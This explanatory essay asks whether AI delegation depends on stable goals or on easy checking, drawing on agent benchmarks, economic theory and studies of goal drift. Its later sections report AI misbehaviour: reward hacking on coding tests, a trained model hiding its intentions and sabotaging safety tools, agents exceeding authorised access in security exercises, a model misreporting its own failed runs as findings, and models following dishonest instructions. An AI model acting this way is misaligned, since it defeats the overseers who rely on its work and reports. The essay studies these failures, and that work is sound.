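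An agent that is slow to adapt to a new goal may keep doing unwanted work in the meantime. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) counts the turns from when a user introduces a new goal until the agent acknowledges it, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. In the paper's example, the user changes the goal at turn 10. The agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, makes a relevant tool call at turn 13 and achieves the goal at turn 15, so its recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

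An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human. On airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92 percent of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 49 percent. These are old models, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. They do show that noticing a new goal was not enough to achieve it, since Claude recovered from fewer changes than GPT-4o but scored higher on the tasks themselves (70 percent against 60).

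The changes in this benchmark are fairly gentle. A typical customer asks to unlock a bank card and then wants to dispute a payment. The second request doesn't cancel the first, so the agent doesn't have to abandon its earlier goal. Rana and colleagues also note that their simulated users often signal the change explicitly.

Speed can be misleading as well. In the Drift-Bench++ retail tests, counting only conversations that ended in success, an agent that couldn't ask questions took an average of 3.0 turns to get a proposal accepted after a change, while the elaborate method took 5.6. When the change altered the correct answer, the agent that couldn't ask succeeded 33 percent of the time and the elaborate method 61 percent. The elaborate method probably used much of the extra time to find out what the customer now wanted.

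### Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three set tasks at once, then one they chose themselves. The set tasks were adding a pizza to an online basket, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money.

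Seven of the twelve changed their request after seeing some or all of the result. Five added dishes once they saw the menu, and three wanted the output in a different format. One asked for a comparison of several vendors after the restaurant's own site had technical problems, which may have been a reaction to those problems rather than a new goal.

Preferences can form during a task. In the aquarium task, ticket prices turned out to vary by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. They could hardly have said at the start which prices to use, because they didn't yet know that prices varied.

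Most simulated users don't change their goals in response to what the agent produces. In IntentFlux, for example, the researchers plan the edits in advance. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer, with agents that watch for something the user wants, such as a suitable house. Its simulated users change their requirements when the agent first reports a match, but they usually keep the core of the request and add conditions. That is a smaller change than a client deciding to go to court instead of settling. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 completed only 72 percent of the tasks with a change, compared with 98 percent of the simpler tasks without one.

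Drift-Bench++ also lets an agent's question prompt the customer to reconsider, but its researchers chose how often this happens, along with the rest of the customers' temperament. The standard customer changes goals at most once and can do so almost as soon as the conversation starts. With the elaborate method, success in retail ranged from 43 percent for customers who avoid giving clear answers to 78 percent for those who want guidance. The assumptions about the user therefore matter at least as much as the choice of agent. Zhang and colleagues describe these personalities as stress tests, not estimates of how common each kind of customer is.

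They also looked for the same problems in 16,596 real conversations on a commercial agent platform. Where two AI judges agreed, 23.7 percent of conversations showed some mismatch between what the user wanted and what they had communicated. That figure includes ordinary misunderstandings, so it doesn't measure how often users changed their goals. All four of the benchmark's kinds of goal change appeared in the conversations.

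The benchmarks are better evidence of how agents cope when a goal changes than of how often goals change. The best figure for frequency is still the one from Claude Code, where users rarely interrupted to change their requirements. The Magentic-UI study suggests that users make many more changes once they have a result to look at, but it had only twelve participants, all from one firm, and the researchers didn't measure how well the agent handled each change.

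### When starting again is cheap

A user whose agent has lost track of the goal can often open a new conversation and state the final version. Gemini 3.5 Flash's results allow a rough estimate of how many extra attempts the failure leads to. The model was right on about 40 percent of the gradable tasks after many changes, and on 95 percent when it received the goal directly. Suppose the user can recognise a wrong answer and each fresh attempt has the same 95 percent chance of being right. Restarting as soon as the goal changes then takes an average of 1.05 attempts, while carrying on and restarting only if the answer is wrong takes about 1.6. If an attempt costs a few cents, saving about half an attempt is not a reason to keep a task from AI.

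Agents can sometimes recover from a goal change without restarting if the user restates the complete goal. In an IntentFlux test where agents used tools to handle deliveries and bookings, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.70 without goal changes and 0.59 with them. When the user restated the complete goal at the end, it scored 0.72.

Discarding the work so far can make agents perform worse when the goal changes. In Zhang and colleagues' DynaRev tests, agents did better when they received a rewritten instruction and kept the browser as it was, but worse when the browser was reset. A half-finished flight search, for example, is still useful even if the traveller now wants a different flight. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study similarly asked to be able to go back to a particular step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

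The benchmarks may exaggerate how much an agent's failure to adapt matters for drafts. A standard Drift-Bench++ customer who has rejected two proposals has only enough patience left for one question. A couple looking at free kitchen drawings might happily reject ten, so an agent that misses a change of mind is a minor nuisance to them.

None of this helps if the agent has already acted irreversibly on the old goal, or if the principal never realises the result is out of date. Magentic-UI asks for approval before steps that can't be undone, but four of the participants found accepting or rejecting the proposed action too limited and wanted to tell the agent what to do instead.

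## Is goal stability the cause, or is it ease of checking?

A user can throw away a bad draft only if they recognise it as bad. Much of the argument for giving AI work with unsettled goals therefore depends on ease of checking, which might also explain why stable tasks seem to be delegated first. Payroll, for example, has a settled goal, but it is also easy to check because an employer can compare this month's totals with last month's.

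Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the boundary of automation used to run between routine and non-routine work, and that AI has moved it to run between work that someone can measure and work that nobody can. In their view, AI can take over any task that someone can reduce to a metric, however much training or prestige the task used to involve.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

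The theory compares two costs for each task. The cost to automate is what an AI system needs to produce the result:

c_A = H / [K × (A + P)]

H is the task's complexity, roughly the number of subtle variables that determine whether a result is right. K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is firms' private data. AI is cheaper than a person when its cost, c_A, is below the person's wage, w. More computing power lowers c_A for every task.

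The cost to verify is what a person needs to find out whether the result is right:

c_H = w × t / S

Here t is the time until the result is known, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a start-up. S is the checker's experience. Checking is affordable when its cost, c_H, is below B, the most that anyone would pay for it.

For example, take a checker who earns $100 an hour and whose experience, S, is 5. Checking a result that proves right or wrong within six minutes costs $2. Checking a company strategy that takes three years to succeed or fail costs about $526,000. Nobody spends three years inspecting the strategy, but Catalini and colleagues include the full wait in the cost because the checker is responsible for any undiscovered mistake in the meantime. Experience makes checking cheaper only if it raises checkers' speed more than their pay. If pay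 rises with S to the power of 1.5, a checker with four times the experience costs twice as much per check.

Work falls into four groups, depending on whether AI can do it more cheaply than people can and whether people can afford to check it. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can do 70 more cheaply, people can afford to check 50, and 40 meet both conditions.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
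|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper | Safe Industrial Zone: 40 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 30 tasks |
| A person is cheaper | Human Artisan Zone: 10 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 20 tasks |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, here 70 − 50 = 20 percent. This understates the share AI could do unchecked, which is 30 percent, because it also subtracts the artisan tasks (10 percent). Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect the gap to widen, because computing power keeps growing while human experience may shrink as AI takes over the junior work that used to provide it.

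Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will often delegate the 30 tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone even though they can't check the results, because the firm gets the savings while much of the cost of a hidden mistake falls on others. If they are right, ease of checking would determine how safely people delegate a task more than whether they delegate it.

Older kinds of automation required someone to spell out the task in full. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI needs only a result that someone can check, even if nobody could have specified it beforehand. This implies that a couple who can't describe their ideal kitchen, but know within a minute that they dislike a drawing, are good customers for AI.

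Neither cost includes the chance that the principal changes their mind. The theory is also hard to test because it formally defines what agents can "measure" as the share of tasks they can do for less than a person's wage. That makes AI cheaper for measurable tasks by definition. A real test would need a separate rating of measurability, which Catalini and colleagues don't provide. Their informal evidence is more persuasive. The first widely adopted AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can judge in seconds.

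### What training rewards

Ease of checking also affects what AI systems learn to do well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader has to produce an enormous number of these scores.

Training a model for ten rounds on 1,000 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem per round, takes 640,000 scores. Grading costs $6,400 if a computer does it for one cent per attempt, and $32 million if an expert does it for $50. Developers can train a second model to predict the expert's scores, but the first model then learns to produce whatever the second scores highly. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats it as a separate research area to work out how to correctly reward behaviour that people can't efficiently judge.

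The grading rule also has to stay the same long enough for the model to learn from it, but the user can still change their mind. The IntentFlux benchmark, for example, has simulated users who revise their requests and a grader that scores the answer against the final version. A developer could train on conversations like these, but they wouldn't include users who change their mind because of the draft, since the developer has to know the final goal to grade the answer. Training therefore clearly favours tasks that a computer can check, and favours stable goals mainly where nobody can script the revisions in advance.

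Some users' complaints fit this account. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of one model, and working out an unstated goal is a different skill from following a goal that has changed.

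If training explains why AI is good at checkable tasks, ease of checking increases delegation both by making AI more capable at those tasks and by making the principal more willing to rely on it. A study that compares only tasks that AI does equally well will miss the effect through capability and so underestimate how much ease of checking affects delegation.

### Four combinations

To separate stability from checking, we need tasks that have one without the other.

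| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| The goal stays the same | Proving a stated theorem. Both hypotheses predict early delegation. | Forecasting something decades ahead. Stability predicts early delegation, and checking predicts late. |
| The goal keeps changing | Writing software that has tests, while the requirements change. Stability predicts late delegation, and checking predicts early. | Setting a company's strategy. Both hypotheses predict late delegation. |

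We can't use theorems and strategy to tell which hypothesis is right, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about them. The forecast and the software are more useful because the predictions differ. People may also require both stable goals and easy checking before they delegate a task, in which case they would delegate theorems early and everything else late. To detect this, we would need to add a term to the regression proposed for O*NET data that multiplies goal revision by ease of checking.

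Catalini and colleagues would instead predict that once AI is cheap enough, firms might hand over both of the hard-to-check tasks without checking the results, especially if the firms won't suffer the consequences of mistakes.

### Theorems

Mathematics is the best evidence that AI can do tasks that aren't routine. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs establish that no method can calculate permanents of every size using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step. People also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,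 noted the announcement of a Lean proof produced with Claude.

AI solved famous open problems in mathematics while it was still failing at parts of ordinary office work. If routineness decided what people could give to machines, those problems should have been among the last tasks to go. Their goals were extremely stable, however, since mathematicians had wanted a proof of the same statement for almost fifty years in one case and for more than a century and a half in the other.

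Proofs written in Lean can't separate the effect of goal stability from that of easy checking, because both come from the exact formal statement of the theorem that Lean needs to check a proof. Once someone has written that statement, the goal is fixed and a computer can test whether a proof meets it. If a mathematician then decides that another theorem would be more interesting, Lean will still accept proofs of the old one. Few theorems have both a computer-checkable proof and an unstable statement, because changing the statement usually means starting a new task.

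AI companies also chose which problems to attempt. They had good reason to pick famous statements whose solutions nobody could dispute, so these successes are partly evidence about what makes a good demonstration. In an ordinary week, a mathematician might drop one conjecture and add an assumption to another. To learn about delegation, we would want to know which parts of that work mathematicians give to AI.

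*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, objects to the companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. It accepts that AI can solve major problems, but argues that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want. Understanding is a very stable goal, but it is much harder to check than a proof, since no program can check whether a community of mathematicians now understands permanents better.

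The declaration therefore offers a comparison within mathematics. Both goals are stable, but AI companies pursued the one that a computer can check. This is only weak evidence for ease of checking, because the companies and the medallists are different principals who want different things. It also isn't clear how far anyone can delegate understanding, since somebody would still have to read even an excellent AI-written explanation of the proof.

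A cleaner comparison would have mathematicians ask an AI for prose proofs of one set of statements and Lean proofs of another, equally difficult set. The goals would be equally stable, but the prose proofs would take experts far longer to check. If mathematicians let AI work alone on the Lean proofs much earlier than on the prose proofs, stability couldn't explain the difference.

### Changing software

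Software with changing requirements provides the opposite test. A developer can run the tests in a minute, but the client may want a different feature by Friday. If goal stability were the deciding factor, people should be slow to give this work to AI.

Developers haven't been slow to delegate software work in general. It accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's API data, and some models lost little accuracy when researchers changed the goal partway through a bug fix. This favours ease of checking as the explanation, but we don't know how often the goals changed in the delegated projects. Developers may delegate a bug fix, which has a settled goal, and keep a feature that the client is undecided about. The low rate of interruptions for changed requirements would be consistent with that.

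Tests also check only what somebody has written them to check. If a client decides that refunds should take two days instead of five, software that still takes five will pass the old test until the developer changes it. Frequent revisions therefore gradually make easily checked software harder to check.

Image generation may be a better example than software. People who ask for a picture often find out what they want by looking at the first few attempts, yet images were among the earliest popular uses that Catalini and colleagues mention. The task is to get a picture the user will accept, however many attempts it takes, so people seem to have turned to AI early here despite unsettled goals. Images are also cheap and easy to throw away, and the user judges every one, so they don't count against the prediction that people supervise unsettled work more closely.

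AI developers are trying to make changing requirements less of a problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question during a coding task and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. OpenAI presents this as a way to handle unclear instructions. It would also give users a chance to mention that they had changed their minds, but only if the model happened to ask about what had changed.

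### Forecasts and research judgment

A pension fund that wants to know the population of Japan in 2060 will probably still want to know it next month. The goal is stable, but the fund must accept or reject the forecast decades before anyone can check whether it was right. There seems to be no data on whether organisations give such forecasts to AI earlier than other work of similar difficulty.

The closest evidence comes from *TASTE*, in which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They picked this task partly because nobody can score it automatically. Some safety research involves forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and a poor choice of project can waste months before anyone finds out.

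Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researcher reported strong confidence. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so most models were hard to distinguish from chance.

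The models' task was the same throughout, so a changing goal can't explain their poor results. They more likely did poorly because the standard is hard to state and hard to train on. But this finding is about ability, and a research group might still let AI choose its projects if the alternative were slow or expensive. The models also didn't have much chance to show what they could do. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the human judges in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used very little computation and couldn't search the web.

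How the benchmark was built may be more informative than the scores. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent among judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. Some researchers had misread a proposal and were correcting their mistake. Others disagreed about whether a technique would work, and a good argument could change their minds. They did not necessarily have different goals for research in either case, but a principal who watched them revise their scores could easily have mistaken this for a change in goals.

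Baig and colleagues also had to discard the cases in which experts were unsure or nearly indifferent, so the judgments they could check were also the most settled ones. Research directors can't set aside close choices, which probably take up most of their time.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders used the same standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of those standards on average in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two scored about the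 same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

These tasks all had stable goals, since the standard didn't change while a model was working, but some standards were easier to state than others. In the October test, models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Stable goals therefore weren't enough to make a task ready for AI.

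Ease of checking wasn't enough either. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one, and the model produced a chart crammed with information. The house style hadn't changed, and anyone on the staff could presumably have seen the problem at a glance, but the model wasn't good enough at the task.

Other mistakes were harder to see. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so severely that 22 percent of its runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the conclusion might have believed it, and would have had to check how the experiment worked to find the mistake.

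Epoch AI's staff now partly automate one task, making basic charts. They dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Benchmarks rarely include an actual decision to delegate like this one. But a basic chart has a stable goal and is easy to check, so both hypotheses predict that the task would be delegated.

### When a stable goal makes checking cheap

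Goal stability and ease of checking may both explain delegation, because a stable goal can make work easier to check. An employer who wants the same thing every month can reuse the same checks, which someone would have to rewrite if the goal changed.

Suppose a set of checks costs W to write and c per use, and the goal stays the same for n results. Checking each result then costs W/n + c. The table uses invented figures, with c = $1.

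| Cost of writing the checks | Results before the goal changes | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 300 | $3 |
| $600 | 6 | $101 |
| $30 | 300 | $1.10 |
| $30 | 6 | $6 |

If the principal will pay up to $20 to check a result, checks that cost $600 to write are worthwhile only for the stable goal. A researcher would find that people delegate checkable tasks and might conclude that stability was irrelevant, even though stability made the tasks checkable. Tomašev and colleagues make the related point that organisations can rely on fixed procedures for verification in stable environments but need people to step in as problems arise in uncertain ones.

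AI should weaken this connection by making checks cheaper to write. With the $30 checks, both goals fall within the principal's limit. So if stability matters mainly because it lowers the cost of checking, people should become more willing to delegate changing tasks as AI gets better at writing tests. If they remain more willing to delegate stable tasks, the cause is more likely the work that agents waste on outdated goals.

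Ease of checking can also make goals less stable, since people change their minds more easily when drafts come quickly. Studies that count revisions after AI has sped up the work could therefore find that the tasks that are easiest to check have the least settled goals.

### Other explanations

Tomašev and colleagues' list of eleven task characteristics contains several more possible explanations. Besides complexity, criticality, verifiability and subjectivity, it includes uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, reversibility and contextuality (how much background information a task needs and how sensitive that information is).

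High stakes could easily be mistaken for an unstable goal as the reason people don't delegate a task. Company strategy changes often, but a bad strategy can also ruin the company, and its directors might keep the decision for that reason alone. Catalini and colleagues expect firms that must pay for their mistakes, as in medicine and finance, to spend more on checking. This could slow delegation or make firms confident enough to delegate more under supervision. Where firms pay little for mistakes, they expect fast delegation with hardly any checking.

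Privacy might hide an effect of stability. Payroll has a stable goal but involves salaries and bank details, which an employer may not want to give to an AI system. A kitchen plan has a less settled goal but reveals much less private information. If employers kept payroll from AI for privacy reasons, the data would understate the effect of stability.

How much goal stability matters probably depends on whether the task can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and argue that tasks with irreversible effects need tighter control. A goal that changes after delegation does the most damage in those tasks, so unsettled goals should discourage delegation much more for irreversible tasks than for reversible ones. If they discouraged people just as much from delegating drafts, the reason would have to be something other than that damage.

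### Where the evidence is thin

Most of the evidence is about tasks whose results are easy to check. The evidence on theorems is strong, but it can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. The evidence on software is plentiful and tends to favor ease of checking, though nobody has published a comparison of how often requirements changed in delegated and undelegated projects.

The cells for hard-to-check work are nearly empty. TASTE and Epoch AI's tests measure what models can do, but capability only partly determines whether people delegate to them. More than half of the workers who develop marketing plans or strategies use AI to do so, but the survey didn't ask whether the AI made any of the decisions. Catalini and colleagues' prediction that firms will delegate strategy unchecked is still theoretical.

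Forecasts would be the easiest place to test this. A pension fund could ask for Japan's population next year and in 2060. The goal is equally stable in both cases, but the first forecast can be checked much sooner. If funds gave AI the one-year forecast first and let it work unsupervised, ease of checking would be the better explanation, provided AI was equally good at both. Software could provide the opposite comparison, between projects with equally good tests whose clients had changed their requirements at different rates before AI was available.

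## Where would misaligned autonomy appear first?

Misaligned autonomy means an AI acting with little supervision toward something its principal does not want, or no longer wants. If people delegate tasks with stable goals first and supervise them least, the earliest cases might appear in those tasks.

1. Principals delegate tasks with stable goals earlier than other tasks, and with less supervision.
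2. Agents on those tasks therefore work longest without new instructions.
3. A principal who revises a goal usually looks at the work, and might notice that something has gone wrong. A principal whose goal never changes misses those chances.
4. An agent that works hard toward a fixed proxy, such as a test score, will eventually find the places where the proxy differs from what the principal wants.
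5. Early failures should therefore cluster in long-running work with fixed goals.

Where misaligned autonomy would appear first depends on what counts as a failure. There are at least three kinds of failure, and one of them should appear first in work whose goal is repeatedly renegotiated.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose an employer has an AI agent run the payroll and judges it by the number of complaints. The agent could do well by fixing mistakes or by making the complaints form hard to find. If it hides the form, it exploits the complaint count as a proxy for correct pay, while the employer's goal stays stable. When the proxy is a score used to train or test a model, researchers call this reward hacking.

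An agent can also pursue an outdated goal, such as ordering the kitchen island after the couple have decided on a table. Or it can influence what the couple want while they are still deciding. If islands are easier for the agent to draw, it might present them so attractively that the couple come to want one. The couple would approve the result, and the agent would not have disobeyed any instruction.

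| Failure | What happens to the goal | Where it should appear first |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a proxy | It stays the same | Long unsupervised work with a fixed score |
| Pursuing a stale goal | The principal changes it and the agent doesn't follow | Work that the principal expected to be stable and left alone |
| Steering the principal | The agent's influence changes it | Work where the principal keeps coming back to decide |

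It may seem odd to place stale goals in work that looks stable, since a goal has to change before it can go stale. But the harm also depends on how long the agent carries on before anyone looks. If changes come at random, the agent notices none of them, and the principal puts things right at the next look, the agent spends this share of its time on a stale goal:

1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ) / x,

where x is the average number of changes between looks. Say an employer changes what they want once in 20 months and looks at the agent's work every six. Then x is 0.3 and the share is about 14 percent. A couple who change their minds twice a month but look at the drawings every day have an x of about 0.07 and a share of about 3 percent. So the agent with the more stable principal can do more unwanted work, though only because that principal looks so rarely.

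### How long does stable work go unwatched?

The argument relies on the latitude version of the hypothesis, so it could still hold even if people used AI for plenty of unsettled work, as long as they supervised that work closely. Some of the most autonomous uses of Claude, such as system monitoring, have very stable goals but also low stakes.

A stable goal doesn't necessarily mean a long unsupervised run, however. A payroll agent might serve the same employer for five years, but employees read its pay slips every month. The argument depends on the time between checks. Leaving more decisions to the agent can lengthen that time, as a stable goal can, since Claude Code took the most actions per instruction when users had made the fewest planning decisions.

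The clearest examples of long unwatched runs come from security tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Their prompts told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no messages from a person.

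The goal stayed the same throughout each run, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing anything beyond the exercise. That fits the argument well. But the testers chose both the fixed goal and the lack of supervision, so the incidents can't show that people normally supervise a model less when its goal is fixed.

### Is a change of mind also an inspection?

Revising a goal gives the principal a reason to check the work, but so does a scheduled review. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of catching an existing error. The table shows the average time until the principal notices the error if checks happen at random times.

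| How often the goal changes | Looking only when it changes | With four routine looks a month as well |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a month | 1 month | 10 days |
| Once a year | 2 years | 15 days |

An error lasts 24 times as long under the stable goal without routine checks, but only about one and a half times as long with them. The missing revisions are therefore a serious problem only if the principal also stops checking, which a principal with a stable goal may be tempted to do after a year of good results. However, a stable goal also makes regular checks take less effort.

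A change of mind can also hide an agent's error. If the couple decide against the kitchen island before reading the plans, they may throw away a drawing in which the oven blocks the door and never learn that the agent makes such mistakes.

Anthropic's assessment includes something close to an experiment on whether evidence about the real situation restrains models. The researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Hints that it was on the real internet made it more willing to acknowledge possible harm but did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence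 was unambiguous.

A supervisor who looked in might have stopped either model, but Opus 4.7 needed to hear that nobody had authorised the attack, while Mythos 5 needed unmistakable proof that the systems were real. The supervisor would not have been changing the goal, since the testers wanted the same thing throughout. To separate the effect of checking in from the effect of changing the goal, researchers could give agents the same long task under three conditions: no contact, a routine check-in, and a check-in at which the goal changes. If routine check-ins caught as many errors as those that changed the goal, stable preferences would matter only because they lead people to check less.

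Economic theory partly supports the idea that agents serve their principals less well when unwatched. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay written with Tom Davidson, reviews models of "agency rents", the extra that agents can keep for themselves because the principal can't fully monitor them. Rents rise as tasks become more complex and opaque, and fall when agents compete for the work. The essay concludes that this literature provides little evidence about AI risk either way, partly because nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. That assumption failed in the security tests, where the testers didn't know that the agent could reach the internet.

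### What happens to a fixed proxy

Strong optimisation exposes the flaws in a proxy because an agent that tries more solutions is more likely to find one that exploits them. Suppose one in every 1,000 solutions an agent might try gets full marks by exploiting a flaw in the test. An agent that tries ten has a 1 percent chance of finding such a solution, and one that tries 1,000 has a 63 percent chance.

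Changing the goal may not help. If the principal wrote a new test after every 100 attempts, and each test had as many flaws as the last, the agent would still have a 63 percent chance of finding a flaw over 1,000 attempts. It could use each flaw for less time. But a principal who keeps the same test for years can repair it whenever someone finds a flaw, while tests written in a hurry for a new goal are likely to have more flaws.

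Coding experiments suggest that how much of the proxy an agent can see matters a great deal. In 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, looked for reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 model. It found 8 cases in 1,087 attempts (0.7 percent) at one set of software tasks, and 39 in 128 (30 percent) at a second set, where the model had to improve machine-learning code to raise a numerical score. METR thought the rates differed because o3 could see the entire scoring function in the second set. The goals were fixed in both sets, so a stable goal alone can't explain the roughly 40-fold difference.

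*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. A similar contradiction arises when a client changes the refund period and nobody updates the test. An agent that satisfies the old test is both exploiting a proxy and pursuing a stale goal. In such cases the revision creates the flaw, contrary to the argument's premise.

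Reward hacking may also spread beyond the tasks where a model learns it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments used in developing Claude. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

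If bad behavior learned on one kind of task also spreads to others outside experiments, failures will appear in different places from where they originate. A model might learn to exploit proxies on coding problems with fixed goals, then behave badly while helping a couple with their kitchen. The argument about preference stability would still offer some guidance on which training is dangerous, but much less on which users should worry first.

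### Do agents keep the goal they started with?

An agent may also drift from a goal that nobody has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm. Each agent managed a portfolio and had one lasting goal, either to make profits or to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in. Different stocks suited each goal, so the researchers could judge the agent by what it bought instead of what it said.

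The main score compares an agent's purchases under pressure with those it made when nothing distracted it. If it normally puts 80 percent of its budget into stocks that suit its goal, but only 60 percent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

In one experiment, the pressure on the agent came from news stories and from emails in which staff and stakeholders complained about the fund's direction. None contained a direct instruction to change its goal. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions. A stronger prompt, which described the goal as the agent's "one and only" and included an instruction to ignore the alternative, reduced drift significantly in every case.

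In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profits for a while before turning to emissions. The longer it had spent on profits, the worse it handled the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 rounds, though in the hardest condition it was slightly slow to sell the old ones. Agents were generally better at buying for the new goal than at selling what they had bought for the old one. A kitchen agent makes the same kind of mistake if it draws the new table but keeps the water pipe for the island's sink.

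The switch shows what an agent might do when a long-held goal ends, though it isn't strictly goal revision because it was part of the original instructions. Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for the drift. Filling the same length of text with one repeated word caused much less drift, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. Filling the agent's past replies with nonsense caused a lot, which suggests that agents tend to imitate their past behavior. Arike and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

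An agent that has processed 200 similar orders has 200 examples of the old goal in its context and one message about the new one. If those examples can outweigh the message, the problem of agents pursuing outdated goals should be worst when a principal changes a goal that has been stable for a long time.

The four models in that study are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, which mostly kept to their goals under pressure. But they often drifted when they took over a run from a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. The finding could matter for firms that use cheap models for routine steps and pass the work to a better one when it becomes difficult.

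An agent with a low drift score may still serve a principal badly if the principal changes their mind. In a real fund, an email from an important stakeholder could be the first sign that the goal is about to change. An agent that ignores every such email will score perfectly in the simulation but may miss a real revision. The stronger prompt could make agents miss these revisions, but the researchers didn't test whether agents given that prompt still followed a legitimate change of goal.

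### When the principal prefers not to say

Sometimes the principal wanted the harmful result. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, on what happens when people delegate a task that rewards cheating. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number.

About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. About 75 percent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report for them ("if the roll is 3, report 3"). When they could only set the machine's goal, on a dial from accuracy to profit, between 12 and 16 percent chose complete honesty. People seem to find it easier to set a goal of profit than to write a rule that misreports the roll.

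Participants didn't change their goals during the task, so these results are about how precisely someone states a goal, not how stable it is. They also don't fit any of the three failures, because the machine did what its principal wanted at the expense of whoever was paying for the rolls. The principal would have no reason to complain, though an outsider who saw only the false reports might call this misaligned autonomy.

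Cases like this could distort a record of incidents. When a company's sales agent misleads customers, the company might say the agent misunderstood a proper goal, and sometimes that will be true. To check, an investigator would need to know whether the company would have accepted the agent's methods if someone had described them in advance.

In the same series of studies, people also wrote instructions for language models and for human agents, and the models were much more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest ones. Using an agent that accepts almost any instruction removes another check, the human clerk who objects, whether or not the goal is stable.

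### Steering a preference that is still forming

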